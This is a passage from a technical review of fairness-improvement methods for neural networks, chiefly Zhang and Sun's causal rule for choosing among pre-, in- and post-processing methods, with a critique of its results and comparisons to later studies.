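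CARE worked well against adversarial inputs, which its authors had not tested. It reduced the success of attacks by 90% and 96% on two networks, while accuracy fell by about 2%. PIAT, a form of training on adversarial inputs, reduced it by 82% and 73%. This seems to contradict Chi and colleagues, who argue that repairs based on a small number of samples rarely generalise to such attacks. However, all the inputs came from a single simple attack, and Xinyu Sun and colleagues apparently generated them before the repair, so the test does not cover an attacker who looks for new weaknesses in the repaired network.

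CARE did less well on fairness, reducing unfairness by at most 44% on average over five cases from the census and credit datasets, against 78% for SHARPEN. ADF, which retrains a network on generated examples of discrimination, also reduced it by at most 44%. Xinyu Sun and colleagues used a different measure of unfairness from CARE's, so their figures do not directly contradict the original average of 61.9%.

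## How the adaptive method chooses a way to reduce unfairness

CARE applies one repair technique to every faulty network. The adaptive method of Zhang and Sun scores neurons much as CARE does, but uses the scores only to choose among three categories of existing fairness methods. Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-processing methods change the model or its training, and post-processing methods change the model's predictions.

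### Ninety trials of existing methods

The idea grew out of a comparison of nine methods, all based on AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM.

| Category | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighing | Gives training examples different weights, so that group and outcome no longer go together |
| Pre-processing | Disparate impact remover | Edits the unprotected attributes to remove differences between groups |
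| In-processing | Meta-algorithm | Adds a fairness constraint to the training objective |
| In-processing | Adversarial debiasing | Trains the network against a second model that tries to guess the protected attribute |
| In-processing | Prejudice remover | Penalises predictions that depend on the protected attribute |
| In-processing | Exponentiated gradient reduction | Trains a series of models with changing penalties for errors, then picks among them at random |
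| Post-processing | Equalised odds | Changes some predictions at random to even out the groups' error rates |
| Post-processing | Calibrated equalised odds | Has a similar aim, but works on calibrated probability scores |
| Post-processing | Reject option | In uncertain cases, favours the disadvantaged group |

Zhang and Sun trained one network on each of four datasets: Adult Income, German Credit, Bank Marketing and COMPAS. Each network had 124 hidden neurons in five layers. They considered the protected attributes individually and in pairs, which gave ten combinations of network and attribute, and therefore 90 trials.

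In 18 of the 90 cases, the gap between groups grew. Most of these cases involved in-processing or post-processing methods. A method could also improve fairness for one attribute and worsen it for another. On the Adult Income dataset, for example, equalised odds improved fairness by about 4% for gender but worsened it by about 20% for race.

The best method varied by dataset. Exponentiated gradient reduction and the meta-algorithm narrowed the gap most on Adult Income, reweighing on German Credit and Bank Marketing, and the reject option on COMPAS. Reweighing was the most dependable, since it narrowed the gap in all ten combinations with little loss of accuracy. Exponentiated gradient reduction did so in nine.

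The meta-algorithm lowered accuracy by about 13% on average, and the reject option lowered it by about 12%. On German Credit, however, all four in-processing methods raised accuracy, but the original network was weak. It classified only 63.3% of applicants correctly. Approving everyone might have done better, since about 70% of the people in the full dataset have good credit.

### A suspicious result on COMPAS

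Accuracy fell most on COMPAS. In one passage, Zhang and Sun report that the meta-algorithm, the prejudice remover and the reject option each lowered it there by more than 40%. Elsewhere they give the loss from the reject option as 35%, or as more than 30%.

The original network was 72.7% accurate. A loss of 35 percentage points would leave about 38%, and a relative loss of 35% would leave about 47%. Both are below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Three methods that do worse than chance on the same dataset suggest a programming error, perhaps a reversal of the two labels. Reversing every prediction would lower accuracy without changing the size of the gap between groups, so the reported fairness gains could still be real.

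Later results make an error more likely. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the reject option to COMPAS with four types of model, including a network with the same hidden layers. On average, the gender gap fell from 28.4 to 5.7 points, while accuracy barely changed (64.6% to 64.7%). On Adult Income, however, the reject option cut accuracy from 84.9% to 77.6%.

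### Why a smaller gap can mean more individual discrimination

Reweighing narrowed the gap between groups in all ten combinations, but it increased individual discrimination in eight of them. The way it sets weights may have caused this increase.

Suppose the training data contain 100 men, of whom 60 have a high income, and 100 women, of whom 20 do. If income were independent of gender, each group would have 40 high earners. Reweighing divides this expected number by the actual number, so a high-earning woman gets a weight of 40/20 = 2 and a high-earning man gets 40/60 ≈ 0.67. In the weighted data, 40% of each group have a high income.

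Now suppose that income depends on working hours and that the men work longer. A network that used only hours would favour men as a group, but changing someone's gender entry would not change its prediction. To fit the weighted data, the network has to predict a high income for women at fewer hours than for men. Changing the gender entry then changes the prediction for anyone whose hours fall between the two cut-offs.

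The reject option directly treats the two groups differently, and it increased individual discrimination in all ten combinations. Only the in-processing methods reduced it with any consistency.

### The selection rule

Zhang and Sun argue that trying every method would take too much computing, so they look for clues inside the original network. They first measure its normal unfairness, using the gap between groups or the rate of individual discrimination, whichever the user wants to reduce. They then force a neuron or input attribute $x$ to each value $\alpha$ in a set $V_x$, measure the unfairness each time, and average the results:

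$$\mathrm{AIE}_x = \frac{1}{|V_x|}\sum_{\alpha \in V_x} \mathbb{E}[y_{\text{fair}} \mid do(x=\alpha)].$$

This is the average interventional expectation (AIE), where $y_{\text{fair}}$ is the chosen unfairness score. For a categorical attribute, $V_x$ contains every value it takes in the training data. For a neuron, $V_x$ contains evenly spaced values between the neuron's lowest and highest values on those data.

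The rule then has three steps:

1. Count as "responsible" every attribute and neuron whose AIE is above the network's normal unfairness.
2. If at most 10% of the attributes and at most 10% of the neurons are responsible, choose post-processing.
3. Otherwise, compute the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, for the AIEs of the responsible attributes and again for those of the responsible neurons. If the attributes vary more, choose pre-processing. If not, choose in-processing.

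A high coefficient means that a few attributes or neurons stand out. Zhang and Sun reason that a method can then focus on those few, but has no clear target when responsibility is spread evenly.

For gender in the Adult Income network, the normal gap is 0.249. Three attributes (25%) and 33 neurons (26.6%) have a higher AIE, so step 2 does not apply. The coefficient is 0.041 for the attributes and 0.152 for the neurons, so the rule selects in-processing. This is a good choice, because exponentiated gradient reduction, an in-processing method, removed 0.248 of the gap.

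The table below gives the rule's choice for reducing the gap between groups, next to the method that reduced it most.

| Network and attribute | Responsible attributes / neurons | Variation: attributes / neurons | Choice | Largest reduction in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 25.0% / 26.6% | 0.041 / 0.152 | In | Exponentiated gradient, 24.8 |
| Adult, race | 16.6% / 28.2% | 0.104 / 0.215 | In | Meta-algorithm, 9.5 |
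| Adult, both | 27.3% / 26.7% | 0.095 / 0.163 | In | Exponentiated gradient, 27.2 |
| German, gender | 73.7% / 46.0% | 0.339 / 0.323 | Pre | Reweighing, 2.3 |
| German, age | 21.1% / 9.6% | 0.160 / 0.096 | Pre | Reweighing, 10.1 |
| German, both | 77.8% / 53.2% | 0.269 / 0.235 | Pre | Reweighing, 7.8 |
| Bank, age | 33.3% / 37.9% | 0.183 / 0.142 | Pre | Reweighing, 4.1 |
| COMPAS, gender | 63.6% / 43.5% | 0.052 / 0.045 | Pre | Reject option, 18.8 |
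| COMPAS, race | 36.4% / 19.4% | 0.056 / 0.034 | Pre | Reject option, 14.0 |
| COMPAS, both | 60.0% / 86.3% | 0.0018 / 0.002 | In | Reject option, 22.2 |

The paper's text gives pre-processing as the choice for Adult Income, but its table and the rule both give in-processing. The reported reduction for age in German Credit also cannot be right, because the original gap was only 9.5 points.

Some choices are very close. For gender and race together in COMPAS, the rule compares 0.0018 with 0.002. If 0.002 is rounded to three decimal places, the true value could be above or below 0.0018. The coefficient for race in Adult Income is apparently based on only two responsible attributes.

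### How often the choice was best

Zhang and Sun claim in the abstract that their approach will "always identify the best fairness improving method". Judged by the gap between groups alone, it identified the best method in seven of ten cases, missing all three on COMPAS. It was right in all ten only when Zhang and Sun subtracted the loss of accuracy from the gain in fairness. For individual discrimination, it was right in eight of ten cases with the same subtraction.

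The perfect score therefore depends on the suspicious COMPAS results. The reject option narrowed the gap most in all three COMPAS cases and lost only because of its reported drop in accuracy. If that drop was really close to zero, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the reject option would probably have won all three and left the adaptive method at seven out of ten. The subtraction also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of fairness, and users may weigh them differently.

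For individual discrimination, the rule may have done worse than always choosing in-processing, the only category that reduced this kind of discrimination effectively. The rule's two misses, for gender in German Credit and age in Bank Marketing, were the only cases in which it selected pre-processing. Always choosing in-processing would have matched the rule's eight successes and probably improved on the two misses.

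Even so, the selected methods narrowed the gap between groups in all ten cases and reduced individual discrimination in nine, with small losses of accuracy.

### Does a high score mean responsibility?

The first step of the rule has a problem that follows from Zhang and Sun's definition of AIE, though they do not discuss it. AIE measures how unfair the network is while a neuron is frozen. If AIE is above the normal level, freezing the neuron has made the network more unfair, which suggests that the neuron normally reduces unfairness.

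Suppose neuron $C$ shifts the favourable rate by 30 points towards men, neuron $D$ shifts it by 10 points towards women, and their effects add up. The normal gap is then 20 points. Freezing $C$ reduces it to 10, and freezing $D$ raises it to 30. Under the rule, $D$ counts as responsible and $C$ does not, although $C$ causes the bias and $D$ partly offsets it.

CARE's fairness score has a related flaw because it includes no comparison with the network running normally. The adaptive method makes this comparison but appears to use it the wrong way round. *NeuFair* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) does the opposite and searches for neurons that make a trained network fairer when switched off.

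The rule could still predict which category works if the neurons that offset bias happen to be distributed in an informative way. But it would then be an empirical pattern without support from the causal explanation, and it would need testing on many networks.

The analysis also seems to leave out the protected attributes. The percentages for Adult Income imply 12 scored attributes when gender or race is considered alone and 11 when both are considered together, and the other datasets with two protected attributes show the same pattern. Leaving them out makes technical sense, because giving everyone the same gender would leave no groups to compare. But the rule then doesn't account for the most direct way gender can affect a prediction.

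### How far the tests go

Zhang and Sun tested the rule on the same networks and datasets that had led them to design it. The ten cases come from only four networks, and a much simpler rule, "in-processing for Adult Income and pre-processing for the rest", reproduces nine of the ten choices in the table. A convincing test would apply the rule, unchanged, to new datasets.

One branch remains untested. Every network had enough responsible attributes or neurons to pass the 10% threshold, so the rule never selected post-processing.

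The choice of method within a category also relies on results that a new user would not have. For pre-processing, Zhang and Sun always prefer reweighing. For the other two categories, they choose the method that improves fairness the most and reduces accuracy the least, which a user can discover only by running the candidates.

This reduces the time the rule can save. The causal analysis took between 106 and 553 seconds, or about five minutes on average. On Adult Income, it took eight to nine minutes, and the rule selected in-processing. A user would still have to run all four in-processing methods and could skip only two pre-processing runs and three adjustments of finished predictions. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on this dataset in two minutes or less with each of the seven fairness methods they tested. The computers differed,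 but the analysis may well have taken longer than the runs it replaced. The rule saves more time when it selects pre-processing, since the user then runs only reweighing.

Zhang and Sun checked whether the choice was stable under small changes in the data. On Adult Income, they randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times, and separately generated new data by perturbing existing records. The selected method remained the best in both checks. However, random splits come from the same population, so they provide little evidence about whether the choice would hold in a different region or a later year.

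### The missing candidate

CARE was not among the nine methods, although Zhang and Sun cite it and adopt its idea of measuring causal effects on fairness. It would have been a natural candidate because it can directly use information about which neurons are responsible for unfairness. The six pre- and in-processing methods train a new model, whose neurons may not play the same roles as those in the old one. So in all its tested choices, the adaptive method discards the weights of the hidden neurons after examining every one of them.

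Reweighing fits the theory particularly loosely. The rule selects it when a few input attributes stand out, but reweighing changes only how much each training example counts, not the attributes themselves.

Newer neuron-level methods such as *FairFLRep* (2025) would give the adaptive method more options. *FairFLRep* locates the weights that contribute most to unfair predictions and corrects them. It was tested on four image datasets and four tabular ones.

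### A causal graph of whole training runs

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, provide an early independent test of the adaptive method. They also use causal analysis to select fairness methods, but they analyse quantities such as accuracy rather than neurons. They apply 12 fairness methods at varying strengths, record accuracy, fairness and robustness, and use an algorithm to infer a graph of which quantities affect which others. They can use this graph to estimate good settings and combine several methods, whereas the adaptive method selects only one.

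They compared the two approaches in six cases from Adult Income, COMPAS and German Credit. The adaptive method narrowed the gap between groups in all six, by 31% to 74%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. These results are good evidence that the method's choices help on newly trained networks, but they do not show that those choices were the best available.

The graph-based approach narrowed the gap by 60% to 99%. It raised accuracy on COMPAS and German Credit but lost slightly more accuracy than the adaptive method on Adult Income. In every case, it improved consistency, a measure of whether similar people receive the same prediction, whereas the adaptive method reduced it.

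Learning a graph takes about 30 minutes once the data exist, but collecting the data means applying the candidate methods many times, which is what Zhang and Sun wanted to avoid. One graph does not work for every task, as the six graphs had 138 edges on average and only 14 in common. Ji and colleagues do not compare their approach with a plain search over combinations of methods, so part of the gain may come from being able to combine methods.

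### Is there a best category to find?

Other studies suggest that the choice of category may matter less than Zhang and Sun assumed in their adaptive method. Ganesh and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, network architecture and random seed for seven in-processing methods. The methods' ranking changed with these settings, and after tuning, several offered similar trade-offs on almost every dataset. Zhang and Sun used the same random seed for each test, so some of their top performers might have ranked lower with another seed or after tuning.

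Ganesh and colleagues therefore recommend looking at other properties too, such as running time and arbitrariness. On Adult Income, predictions for 17% of people varied between ordinary models of similar accuracy. With adversarial debiasing, predictions varied for 47%.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Zhang and Sun, who claim that post-processing "should rarely be the choice". They trained about 11,000 models on census and medical survey data. They found that post-processing the most accurate model, by setting a separate cut-off for each group, matched or beat every pre- and in-processing method they tested, including exponentiated gradient reduction.

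Cruz and Hardt also explain how earlier comparisons can put post-processing at a disadvantage. Standard post-processing makes error rates exactly equal, while other methods usually make them only approximately equal and so lose less accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore compare all methods at the same level of inequality. However, their result concerns equal error rates, whereas Zhang and Sun measured differences in the rate of favourable predictions. Post-processing also remains a poor choice for reducing individual discrimination, because separate cut-offs for different groups create it.

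Practical constraints can determine the choice of method before any analysis begins. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) lists access to data, control over training and computing resources among these constraints. A bank that buys a finished model and sees only its predictions cannot use pre- or in-processing, or run the adaptive method's analysis of neurons.

A rule for choosing a fairness method should also include the option of using none. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found in tests on seven datasets that a well-tuned ordinary model could match or surpass specialised methods, and that no specialised method was consistently best.

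The size of the gap also does not show who gained and who lost. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined eight methods on 44 tabular-data tasks. Favourable predictions became much more common for disadvantaged groups in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and much less common for advantaged groups in 31.3% to 62.5%. Applying a method only to the disadvantaged group avoided most of this loss and raised the overall rate of favourable predictions by an average of just one percentage point.

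Developers still need some way to choose a method. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested 12 methods with seven types of model that predict strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. They trained the models on patients from one group of US states and tested them on later patients from other states, where the share of Black patients was three times as high. Only 27.4% of the runs with a single method narrowed the gap in positive predictions between groups, and on average the gap grew by 6 percentage points.

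Combining methods was no safer on average, but the best combinations worked very well. Combining reweighing, a balanced ensemble of models and a reject-option adjustment cut one model's gap from 3.2 points to 0.6 and slightly raised its accuracy. Souligne and colleagues found this combination by testing many alternatives. They suggest automating the selection in future work, because there are soon too many combinations to test them all.
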